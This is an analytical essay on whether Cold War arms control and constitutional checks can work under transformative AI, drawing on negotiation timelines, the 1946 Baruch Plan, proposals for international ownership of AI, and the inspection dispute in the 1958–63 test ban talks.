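# Do classic arms control and constitutional designs still work under transformative AI?

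## Which conditions the classic designs relied on, and what transformative AI may change

Arms control is agreement between rivals to limit their weapons or dangerous activities, such as nuclear testing. The best-known examples come from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union bargained for about three decades over tests, missiles and missile defences while each kept enough warheads to destroy the other. Constitutional design tries to prevent one person or faction from gathering all the power within a country. The standard method is the separation of powers, which divides authority among bodies (usually a legislature, an executive and courts) that can block one another.

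Classic arms control and constitutional designs both relied on facts about the world that transformative AI may change. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy, science and state power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The forecast scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that superhuman AI would exceed that scale of change within a decade. Developers train and run these systems with computing power, called compute, which engineers measure in operations or in chips.

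Both people who want to govern AI and people who want to win a race for it have drawn on nuclear history. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) criticises a US congressional commission's recommendation of a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has instead suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, as a model, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. Whether either model makes sense for AI depends on why the original worked.

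### Checks inside states and checks between states

Rivals who sign an agreement need verification, a way to judge whether the other side is complying. A state can do some of this with its own remote monitoring, such as satellites, without needing anyone's permission at the time. Treaties call this "national technical means". Closer inspection, such as a visit to a missile base, requires the other side's consent, which has usually been the hard part of the negotiation.

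Nuclear verification has two main forms, safeguards within a state and arms control verification between states. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, written with James McKeon, complains that writers on AI conflate the two. Safeguards are needed because nuclear technology has both civilian and military uses. The IAEA keeps accounts of nuclear material and inspects plants to detect in time whether anyone has diverted a significant quantity towards weapons. In arms control verification, the parties have agreed on some restriction, often one that lets both keep weapons, and each wants to know whether the other is complying. The methods range from the very intrusive inspections allowed by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles to the worldwide network of remote sensors under the 1996 test ban treaty.

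An AI agreement would probably need both kinds at once. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) works through a deliberately demanding case in which the United States and China must each declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation. National law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed secretariat would compare those records with chip inventories and ask for access where something looked wrong. The agreement would therefore depend on the checks each government imposes on its own companies, and if those checks failed, the other government could not easily tell the failure from cheating.

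Panda and McKeon warn that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, at home as well as abroad, although available technology has also limited it. They expect the same for AI.

### Five conditions

An enabling condition is a fact about the world that a design needed in order to work, whether or not its authors stated it. Five of them recur across the history of arms control and constitutions:

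1. Technology changes slowly enough for people to negotiate about it.
2. Outsiders can see and count the thing that the agreement limits.
3. States hold that thing.
4. Neither side expects a lead to bring lasting victory.
5. Rulers need the cooperation of many people.

No design relied equally on all five conditions. A telephone or teleprinter line between two capitals works without anyone counting weapons, and a constitution depends far more on the need for people's cooperation than on the visibility of missiles. If AI removes one of these conditions, designs that never needed it can still work.

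### Is there time to negotiate?

Arms treaties have typically taken years to negotiate. The dates below run from the start of formal talks to signature. For the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, they start instead with the first full draft by a major government.

| Agreement | What it limited | Negotiation | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Nuclear tests, except underground | October 1958 to August 1963 | nearly 5 years |
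| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Spread of nuclear weapons | August 1965 to July 1968 | nearly 3 years |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Germ and toxin weapons | July 1969 to April 1972 | nearly 3 years |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Missile defences | November 1969 to May 1972 | 2½ years |
| INF Treaty | Ground-launched missiles of intermediate range | November 1981 to December 1987 | 6 years |
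| START I | Long-range nuclear weapons | June 1982 to July 1991 | 9 years |
| New START | Long-range nuclear weapons | May 2009 to April 2010 | 11 months |

Further delays often followed signature. START I entered into force only in December 1994. New START was the exception, probably because its negotiators inherited fifteen years of working definitions and inspection practice from START I. They could also count on missiles staying roughly the same throughout the negotiations.

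A negotiation as long as START's that opened with the release of GPT-3.5 in 2022 would end in 2031. The most recent evidence of how much AI can change in that time comes from pretraining loss. A language model first learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the newer rate, loss falls as much in ten months as it would have fallen at the older rate during the six years that the INF talks lasted.

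That comparison holds only if the newer rate lasts, and the steep line covers less than a year. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests a more mundane explanation. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and the company's Greg Brockman described the model it finished around March 2026 as bringing two years of research to fruition at once. On this reading, the kink reflects a backlog clearing. gw treats this as the default explanation, not an established one, which seems fair given how few models the steep line is based on.

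Broader measures also show a speed-up, though a milder one. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the group's capabilities index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. But one of the four metrics in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* showed no acceleration. That metric gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist argues that the industry's apparent series of speed-ups is really two companies speeding up once each, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. The same change in training methods could explain both, without AI helping to improve AI.

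The shortest forecasts depend on whether AI is now speeding up its own development. Earlier in November, METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, translates this estimate into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. The estimate shocked the group because, less than three months before, even their most aggressive model had given under a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By then, a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the best human researchers in the world without AI. They also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar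 work before 2028 at 35–65%.

The authors say that they wrote quickly and that the METR report is their single biggest source of evidence. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, finds that the same report strongly supports shorter timelines but only moderately supports runaway acceleration, since nobody yet knows whether the loop of AI improving AI accelerates when compute is fixed. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is much more skeptical. Naam compares forecasts of the length of task AI can finish with 80% success against data on how staff at OpenAI and Google actually use AI. The task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, and the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October.

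Naam's figures are a good reason to doubt that AI will do years of unsupervised work by next year, but a weaker reason to think that diplomats have time. A treaty has to define what it covers, and a doubling in the rate of progress every few years would already make that difficult.

There may be two ways round the problem. First, negotiators could limit a measured quantity and leave the technology undefined. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss, and pass each one only when their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a given milestone. Kaplan (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief science officer in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks in basing limits on loss. One drawback is that loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which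 models learn to solve science problems and write code. Direct tests of ability also have problems. In another METR study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they grow. Second, negotiators could settle definitions and inspection methods before the politics allow a deal, as New START suggests and Panda and McKeon recommend.

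### Can anyone see and count it?

Satellites can photograph missile silos, and the closest equivalent for AI is the data centre. Daley points out that data centres and their power sources are visible infrastructure, that an agreement could require operators to hand over logs, and that chips might one day prove cryptographically how they were used without revealing the training method.

A trained model is a file of numbers, or "weights", that anyone with access can copy. According to Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, export controls have historically worked far less well on software and data than on physical goods. Even chips are harder to find than uranium, because they give off no radiation. However, Baker (2023), who studied nuclear verification for its lessons, thinks the difficulties could be reduced to a level that nuclear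 inspectors have managed before, provided that agreements focus on chips and engineers develop the methods in advance. This approach could help inspectors monitor the making of new models, but it would do much less to control copies of models that already exist.

### Do states hold it?

Governments developed and controlled nuclear weapons, whereas private firms lead AI development for commercial reasons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which records a roundtable of more than 60 specialists, compares the Manhattan Project's cost of under $50 billion with more than $400 billion of current investment in AI data centres. Participants concluded that the US government has limited direct influence over how AI develops, and that a body modelled on the IAEA might not suit it. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in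 Artificial Intelligence*, adds that the experts whom governments would consult on AI have closer ties to commercial interests than nuclear scientists on state programmes had.

One can object that a government doesn't need to own a technology if it can bind whoever does. States already bind private industry in this way. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, international inspectors visit commercial chemical plants because member states have passed laws that let them in. Daley's imagined treaty takes the same approach. It is less clear whether governments have the will to bind AI companies. In the podcast discussion *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI domestically is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and should come first.

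### Does either side expect to win for good?

A state that expects its lead to become large and lasting enough to dominate its rivals has little reason to accept limits. Daley's bargain assumes that neither Washington nor Beijing thinks a small temporary lead will turn into a long monopoly. If one of them does, the laggard may still welcome monitoring, but the leader has no incentive to take part. Daley says the analysis assumes this shared interest and does not establish it.

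People disagree about how long an AI lead would last. If AI speeds up its own development, a lead of a few months could become permanent. But rivals may steal the technology behind a lead. Lifland and colleagues, who expect very fast progress, also think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher built in the near future, and maybe the weights too. Such theft might make both sides more willing to bargain, though it would also give more actors access to the system.

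### Do rulers still need people?

Kings and presidents have needed other people to pay taxes, work and fight. This need gives citizens leverage over their rulers. It also gives constitutional checks much of their force, because officials can block an order by refusing to carry it out. AI that could do all white-collar work would weaken this leverage, and AI that could also police and fight would weaken it further. People who, like Naam, reject forecasts that such AI will arrive soon have reason to expect this change much later, or only in some kinds of work.

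Formal checks can be weak even now. Gibbons notes that the US president alone may order a nuclear launch, though members of Congress have tried to change this for first use, and that some other nuclear states require more than one person to decide. Gibbons compares this to the heads of AI companies, who also individually make decisions that could eventually harm millions of people.

### How far nuclear history can guide

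*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, gives the fullest answer to why researchers study the old cases when so many of the conditions behind them are in doubt. Hatz ran keyword searches in two scholarly databases, on a preprint server and on the open web, then checked the reference lists of the results. The review includes works that are mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. Hatz excluded works that did not engage properly with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only argued for extending existing law to particular AI applications.

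The 43 fall into four problem areas. Some deal with the early years of a transformative technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first attempts at control. Others address international security and strategy, using the vocabulary of deterrence and arms races. A third group concerns international institutions and agreements, with the IAEA as both the favourite and the most criticised model. The fourth group, which is newer and more optimistic, draws lessons from the regulation of nuclear power plants for domestic safety rules, liability and accident reporting.

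Hatz's central finding is that most criticisms of the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons overlook how writers use it. Critics say that AI is a general-purpose technology, digital, fast-moving and in private hands, and Hatz accepts all of this. But an analogy can be useful without close similarity, in three ways. First, it provides concepts for describing precisely how competition over AI differs from deterrence between nuclear powers. Second, it makes bold options respectable, because serious people in the 1940s proposed handing the most dangerous technology of their day to an international body. Third, it provides warnings, and these come from the differences between the two cases. For instance, Soviet spies got through the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which led Ord, in a 2022 study, to argue against postponing safety work until just before powerful AI arrives, since rivals would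 be close behind and little time would remain.

The review shows how scholars use the nuclear analogy, but not whether this leads to good policy. Its selection rules also favour scholars who already thought nuclear history was useful. Hatz does raise the problem that, given the pace of AI, the most relevant nuclear comparison may change before researchers can finish studying it.

Nuclear policy specialists Ankit Panda and Christopher David LaRoche make the opposing case in a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay. In a line quoted by Gibbons, they write that nuclear weapons offer "no comparable analog" to the public release of a capability that is generally usable, improvable and potentially transformative. No government has ever released a working warhead for anyone to use and improve. Nuclear governance therefore offers no precedent for managing the release of a model, the point at which, according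 to Gibbons, the danger shifts to malicious use downstream.

The objection is strongest when a developer publishes a model's weights. Inspectors then have no stock to count and governments have no single holder to bind, so two of the five conditions fail, and no later agreement can restore them. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can still withdraw or restrict the model, and in that case the custody and inspection practices of nuclear arms control remain of some use. Panda seems to accept this kind of distinction. In an essay meant as a companion to the *Foreign Affairs* piece, Panda and McKeon describe verification as one of the areas where the troubled analogy does offer useful guidance.

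Much of what Hatz defends therefore survives the criticism, because a warning or a concept can apply even if the two technologies do not resemble each other at the moment of release. Copying nuclear institutions wholesale does require some such resemblance. But borrowing concepts also carries a risk, which Hatz's review plays down. Gibbons complains that the phrase "Manhattan Project" has caught on with officials and is steering policy the wrong way.

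## The Baruch Plan of 1946 and proposals for international ownership of advanced AI

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up once an international authority controlled the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry everywhere. The Soviet Union rejected the offer. Some writers on AI now want to revive the idea behind the plan, that no single government should own a technology this dangerous. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) study the episode for lessons that might apply to AI. They concentrate on the American side because historians have written much less about the Soviet one.

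### An authority that owns the mines

The plan began with a committee that the US State Department set up in January 1946 under Dean Acheson, the department's second-in-command. The committee passed the work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, wartime head of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, taught the others how an atomic bomb worked and then wrote most of the report. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

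In Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants call it unrealistic to rely on a simple agreement to outlaw atomic weapons, and they see no promise in adding international inspection to such an agreement. A country could use much the same mines, refineries and reactors for electricity or for bombs, so an inspector who found a uranium refinery would have to work out what its owners intended.

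They proposed making the refinery itself illegal unless an international body ran it. This body would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium in the world, according to the chapter on raw materials in Atomic Archive's text. Anyone else who mined uranium would be breaking the rules, whatever their stated purpose.

The body, called the Atomic Development Authority, would also run the refineries and do all the dangerous work, including research on atomic explosives. Countries could keep their own power plants, using fuel that the authority had "denatured" by mixing in another isotope so that it would not explode. Denaturing was the weakest part of the scheme. The consultants admitted that a large enough plant could remove the added isotope, other scientists attacked the idea within weeks, and it never worked as the consultants had hoped.

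The consultants planned more carefully for the agreement's collapse. The authority would spread its plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that if one government seized those on its soil, others could do the same. According to a history of the plan published by Los Alamos National Laboratory, enforcement depended on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. The United States would hand over information first, then plants, and finally bombs. However, the consultants set no date for the United States to stop making bombs, and left open whether the authority would destroy or keep the existing ones.

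### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress and conservatives trusted, to present the plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work. He opened his speech to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June by telling delegates that they had come to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). His plan differed from the consultants' version in several ways. Private companies would keep mining and refining uranium, and the authority would license or inspect them. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and the permanent members of the UN Security Council would be unable to veto the punishment. The process would start with a survey of Soviet resources.

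Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, put forward a plan with nearly the opposite order of events.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous nuclear work | International authority, which also owns the mines | International authority, but private firms keep the mines | Each state |
| When the US gives up its bombs | At the end, with no date | Once controls and punishments are working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
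| What the USSR reveals first | Information on its facilities, in stages | Its raw materials, in an opening survey | Nothing specific |
| Who punishes a violator | Mostly left to other states | The UN, with no veto | Each state under its own law, with the Security Council veto intact |

Baruch spent much of the following months arguing about the veto. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and the commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, all thought this was a mistake. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to fight it, and a UN vote would make little difference. But Baruch had repeatedly told the American public that the veto mattered, which made it hard for him to give way. In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, attacked the plan before the General Assembly and called Baruch "conceited".

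### The votes of December 1946

The Commission had to report to the Security Council by the end of the year, and Baruch wanted it to accept or reject his plan before then. On 20 December he settled for a Canadian compromise, under which delegates accepted the plan in principle and left the wording to a working committee. The Harvard Crimson's *Formula for U.S. Atomic Control Approved by U.N. Commission* (1946) reports a vote of ten to none, with Poland abstaining and Gromyko withdrawing from the discussion in protest.

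Before the final vote, Poland tried to stall. The Australian Delegation to the United Nations, in a telegram to its Department of External Affairs, reported suggesting that the Soviet Union and Poland abstain and list the passages they objected to. The Americans then pressed for a vote. Peter Kihss of the *New York Herald Tribune*, whose dispatch appears in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, reported another ten to none on 30 December, this time with both countries abstaining. Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but Kihss's report shows that it took place in the Atomic Energy Commission, where an abstention did not block the plan. The plan still had to go to the Security Council, which had it on its agenda by February 1947 (UN Security Council, *Hundred and Sixth Meeting*), and there the Soviet Union could use the veto that Baruch wanted to abolish.

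### Why it failed

In the 2025 RAND report *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance*, Boudreaux and colleagues blame the Baruch Plan's failure mostly on its terms. As Hatz summarises their argument, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and any AI proposal that locks in one country's lead will look just as unfair to its rivals.

Good evidence from the time supports this. Wallace wrote to Truman in July 1946 that the Soviet Union held only "two cards", American ignorance of its scientific progress and American ignorance of its uranium. Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* asked why the Americans could keep making bombs through most of the transition. A physicist advising the Soviet delegation expected any international authority to be American in practice.

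But fairer terms might not have been enough. According to the historians whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, Stalin had fully committed to a Soviet bomb after August 1945 and would have been unlikely to accept any international control. Gromyko said forty years later he was certain Stalin would not have given up the project. Soviet documents are a little less conclusive. University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* describes Stalin and Molotov as following the talks carefully without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable. They may have been waiting for a better offer, but they would also have followed the talks carefully if they were using them for propaganda and intelligence, as historians think they were.

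It is also hard to think of an order of steps that both sides could have accepted. Each government proposed that the other take the first big risk. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it which Soviet sites to bomb. Moscow had some reason to worry about this, since several American generals favoured attacking before the Soviet Union had a bomb of its own. If the United States had given up its bombs first, Western Europe would have faced a much larger Soviet army without them. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, attributes the failure to countries' reluctance to surrender sovereignty, which is true but rather too general to be of much use.

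The American side had its own reasons not to try harder, many of them rooted in secrecy. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, usually estimated that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. He based this partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, which critics couldn't discuss. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had overseen wartime science, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Groves won the argument inside the government, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Secrecy also hid how little the United States would have given up. A January 1946 war plan called for 196 bombs, but the country had about seven at the end of that year.

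American domestic politics also hindered international control. Truman appointed Baruch largely to please Congress, bypassing his own atomic experts, and soon regretted it. News of a Soviet spy ring in February 1946 turned the public towards military control of atomic energy. Meanwhile, the scientists who had campaigned hardest for international control spent much of their effort on a separate fight over who would run the American programme.

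Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan had more than enough reasons to fail, and that better policymaking probably would not have saved it. They also warn that this is only one case. Stalin's determination probably mattered most, because it would have defeated even a well-designed offer. Baruch's terms made it easy for Stalin to refuse in public, and they also obscured whether he would have accepted a better offer.

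Judged against the five conditions, 1946 was a fairly good time to try. Governments held the technology, and the talks took six and a half months, while the next nuclear power was still three years away. Counting was harder, since the Americans badly misjudged how much uranium the Soviet Union could get. The fourth condition failed most clearly, because many officials in Washington expected the American lead to last for decades. Citizens' leverage over their rulers played little part in the design.

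### Who would own the AI, and who would vote?

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager revive the Acheson-Lilienthal idea most directly in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024). They see four ways of governing states' military AI that might work: limiting its spread, intrusively monitoring every country's development of it, creating an "International Monopoly", or letting one country pull so far ahead that it dominates. Under the International Monopoly, a single organisation would control the most advanced AI. They think it is too early to say whether this is more feasible than limiting AI's spread or monitoring its development. But they want governments to consider it, partly because they can find no clear case of great powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

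An international monopoly on training the most advanced AI models would probably need less invasive monitoring, though it might reduce national sovereignty. The reasoning behind the 1946 Baruch Plan helps explain why. If only one organisation may train these models, any rival training run is a violation, so an inspector who finds one doesn't have to judge what the model is for.

A single organisation could still divide control among its members in very different ways. Some researchers and campaigners want a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory, where each member state has one vote however much it pays. The satellite consortium Intelsat, founded in 1964, tied votes to investment, and the United States began with 61% of the votes. The Soviet Union stayed out and later set up a rival network. If an AI project gave each country an equal vote, the United States would have to give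 up control of systems that its own companies built. China would be joining what amounted to an American company if votes depended on investment. Giving both countries a veto might persuade them to join, but the project could then act only when they agreed.

A cartel would avoid some of these problems. A paper in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that arms control is ill-suited to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, and proposes an "AI cartel" instead. Members of a cartel, in the ordinary sense of the word, keep their own plants and agree on what to produce, so nobody would have to hand over a model. But there would again be several lawful programmes to watch, so the main advantage of a monopoly would be lost.

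### Handing over something that can be copied

Any joint project would have to decide what the leader gives up and when. This is harder than in 1946 in one respect, because a company can hand over a model's weights and keep a copy, which a government could not do with a bomb. The rival would gain the model but could not be sure that the leader had given anything up, and if the project collapsed, the leader could not take the weights back. Chips are better to transfer, because a chip in the project's data centre can't also be in a national one. The leader would then be giving up the capacity to build future models more than its present models, and the project would have to order its steps around transfers of hardware.

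The laggard, meanwhile, would have to reveal its chips and data centres early, since nobody can enforce a monopoly without knowing who else could train a model. Baruch's plan also opened with a survey, and a list of data centres could also serve as a list of targets. A survey that covered cyber weapons would be worse still because, as Emery-Xu and colleagues point out, they derive almost all their usefulness from secrecy, whereas explosives remain as powerful after they are counted. A fairer design would have both countries declare their hardware on the same day and in the same detail. That would remove Wallace's objection, although the side with fewer chips would still confirm its weakness.

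Enforcement looks slightly better than in 1946, when the only serious sanction was war, because an AI authority could cut off a violator's supply of new chips. In practice, the United States and its allies would have to do this, because they control most of the supply chain for the best chips. The Soviet physicist's complaint about an authority that was really American would apply again. The consultants' "strategic balance" would also protect members less well. Seizing a reactor gave a government only that reactor, but a government that seized a data centre holding the project's weights would have the whole model and could run it on as many chips as it had.

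### What is different now

Private companies own the leading models, so an international owner would first have to buy them out or take them over. Business interests can strongly shape a plan even when the industry is tiny, as they did when Baruch left mining in private hands before civilian nuclear power existed. AI companies have far more to lose. They also need to sell access widely to make money, as AI Frontiers notes, which is hard to reconcile with keeping the technology in one place.

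The same article argues that AI's strategic value is continuous, whereas a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't. If so, there is no natural point at which a model becomes dangerous enough to belong to the authority. *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, by the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, partly answers this objection by noting that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where peaceful use ended. Diplomats and engineers had to negotiate that line over many years because the technology did not supply one. Still, they were arguing about materials whose physics stayed the same. An AI authority would have to keep moving the line as more efficient methods let smaller projects reach the same ability.

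People often add that AI has had no Hiroshima to make the danger plain. Röhrlich accepts this difference but thinks it is too simple to say that the shock of 1945 convinced leaders to stop the bomb from spreading. Many of those who built the early nuclear order thought they could not stop the spread, and the first international nuclear agency was founded more than a decade later. American polls from the time support Röhrlich, as they show a public divided over who should own the bomb even after Hiroshima. In September 1945, about 70% of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, though 90% thought the country couldn't keep it for long. In October, 67% wanted the major countries to agree never to use atomic bombs in war, but only 17% supported control through the Security Council.

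A short AI lead could make an agreement on international ownership easier or harder to reach. Zaidi and Dafoe list equal military power among the few things that might have made a bargain possible in 1946. If an AI lead lasts only months, the leader has less to give up than Truman did, and may prefer a share in a joint project to the risk of falling behind. But a leader that expects those months to prove decisive would think it reckless to hand anything over. Boudreaux and colleagues are pessimistic. They think the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only after each had become vulnerable to the other, and that an AI agreement will have to wait for a similar shared idea of stability.

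The United States led in atomic technology when it proposed the Baruch Plan in 1946. The National Institute for Public Policy describes the opposite pattern in 2025, with the United States publicly committed to winning the AI race and China's premier, Li Qiang, proposing a World AI Cooperation Organization in July. Li's proposals covered technology sharing and governance frameworks, which fall far short of joint ownership.

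### Could a crisis change this?

Current politics may be a poor guide to what governments would accept after a disaster. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress on global AI governance may become feasible only when the consequences of inaction become too severe. Events in the 1940s partly support this. Within months of Hiroshima, the State Department had adopted proposals that would have sounded absurd a year earlier. Even Groves told Congress in January 1946 that the country needed either an enforceable world agreement outlawing atomic weapons or outright supremacy. Zaidi and Dafoe think this shift required both a spectacular technology and a sense, created by the war, that ordinary politics had failed.

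That opening was short. The spy scandal broke six months after Hiroshima, the consultants finished their report a month later, and Baruch spoke three months after that. By the middle of 1946 the Truman administration had given up whatever hope it had and was negotiating mainly for show. Secrecy had kept almost everyone from working on a plan before August 1945, so detailed planning began only after the opportunity had opened. Supporters of a joint AI project could avoid that delay by settling ownership, votes and the order of steps in advance. There is at least some support for drastic measures before any catastrophe. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely.

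A crisis can also make violent options respectable. When only the United States had nuclear weapons, the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum threatening to bomb the Soviet Union's atomic facilities unless it accepted the Baruch Plan. Bertrand Russell, widely known as a pacifist, also called for threatening war. Truman never issued such an ultimatum, partly because the public was tired of war and partly because the United States had few bombs and poor information about where to drop them. A government with a short lead in AI and a detailed list of its rival's data centres might be more tempted to issue one.

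## The test ban talks of 1958 to 1963 and how much inspection an AI agreement would need

In October 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks on a nuclear test ban. The idea was far more modest than the Baruch Plan, since each country would keep its bombs and only stop testing new ones. Even so, the talks nearly failed over how often foreign inspectors could enter the Soviet Union. The treaty that the three governments signed in August 1963 avoided the problem by not banning the tests that needed inspecting.

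### Three inspections or seven

Other countries can detect a nuclear test in the atmosphere from its radioactive debris, but seismologists at the time could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The American and British governments therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. In a joint statement of April 1962, reprinted in HistoryCentral's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1962), they complained that Soviet representatives had rejected any such inspection on Soviet territory. According to ADST (2016), an archive of diplomats' recollections, the Western governments also feared that a loosely controlled test ban would set a bad precedent for later treaties.

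Soviet negotiators wanted inspections by invitation only, because they regarded compulsory ones as espionage. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in the appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, cite a top-secret American paper from 1963 which concluded that Moscow's main worry, as in 1946, was that inspectors might find new targets for an attack on Soviet forces.

According to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, Khrushchev gave up his absolute opposition to inspections in a letter of 19 December 1962 but offered only two or three a year. Kennedy replied that he was encouraged (*Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, 1963). He also said that eight or ten were required, according to Realtime1960s. On the day of Kennedy's reply, the Soviet ambassador told the American diplomat Averell Harriman over dinner that "the difference now was only how many" (Office of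 the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, December 28, between Dobrynin and Harriman*).

Moscow may have thought it was offering what Washington had asked for. The American ambassador was to deny, if the question arose, that the United States had ever meant to suggest it would accept only two to four inspections, according to a note in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*. In the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, an American negotiator recalled answering "emphatically no" to two or three visits by invitation.

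By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven. In April the Western governments proposed about 30 visits over seven years, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*. That is slightly more than four a year, little more than one above the Soviet offer. The two sides still could not agree, partly because they also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty.

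### What seismology could not settle

Seismologists could estimate how many tremors would go unexplained and how small an explosion had to be for their instruments to miss it, but they could not say how much risk of missing a secret test a government should accept.

Suppose instruments recorded 70 unexplained tremors in a year and inspectors visited some of them at random. If one tremor was a secret test, three visits would have a 4% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 10% chance. If a country needed five tests to develop a new warhead, the chance of finding at least one would be about 20% with three visits and 42% with seven. Real inspectors would do better by picking the most suspicious tremors. But even with exact figures, Kennedy would not have known whether a 42% chance of detection was enough to deter Khrushchev.

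Opponents of a ban could also point to ways of cheating that nobody had ruled out, such as decoupling, which meant muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but its usefulness depended on the local rock, how hard the cavity was to dig, and whether the digging would give the test away. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, says that opponents assumed the easiest conditions for a cheater while supporters stressed the difficulties. Both sides made technical arguments, but neither side's standard followed from the science alone.

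In July 1963 Khrushchev signalled that he would accept a ban that exempted underground tests, which the Western governments had long preferred as a fallback. JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* says that this removed the need for the inspections that worried the Kremlin. Negotiators in Moscow finished in 12 days. The treaty bans explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and allows underground ones if their radioactive debris stays within the testing country's borders (Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*). Underground testing then increased (EBSCO). The treaty did much more to reduce fallout than to slow weapons development.

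Most of the five conditions held in 1963. Governments did all the testing, and bomb tests changed little during the talks. Public protest over fallout gave leaders a reason to settle. The parties banned the tests they could detect from outside and left the rest alone. A similar AI treaty might restrict building very large data centres but not what happens inside them. Developers might respond as weapons designers did, by moving the work somewhere harder to see, such as several smaller sites.

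### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals arm when they could in principle negotiate the same balance of power without the expense. Countries spent about 2.2% of the world's output on their militaries in 2016. The usual explanation is that rivals fear secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a government can prove that it is not arming by letting its rival inspect it.

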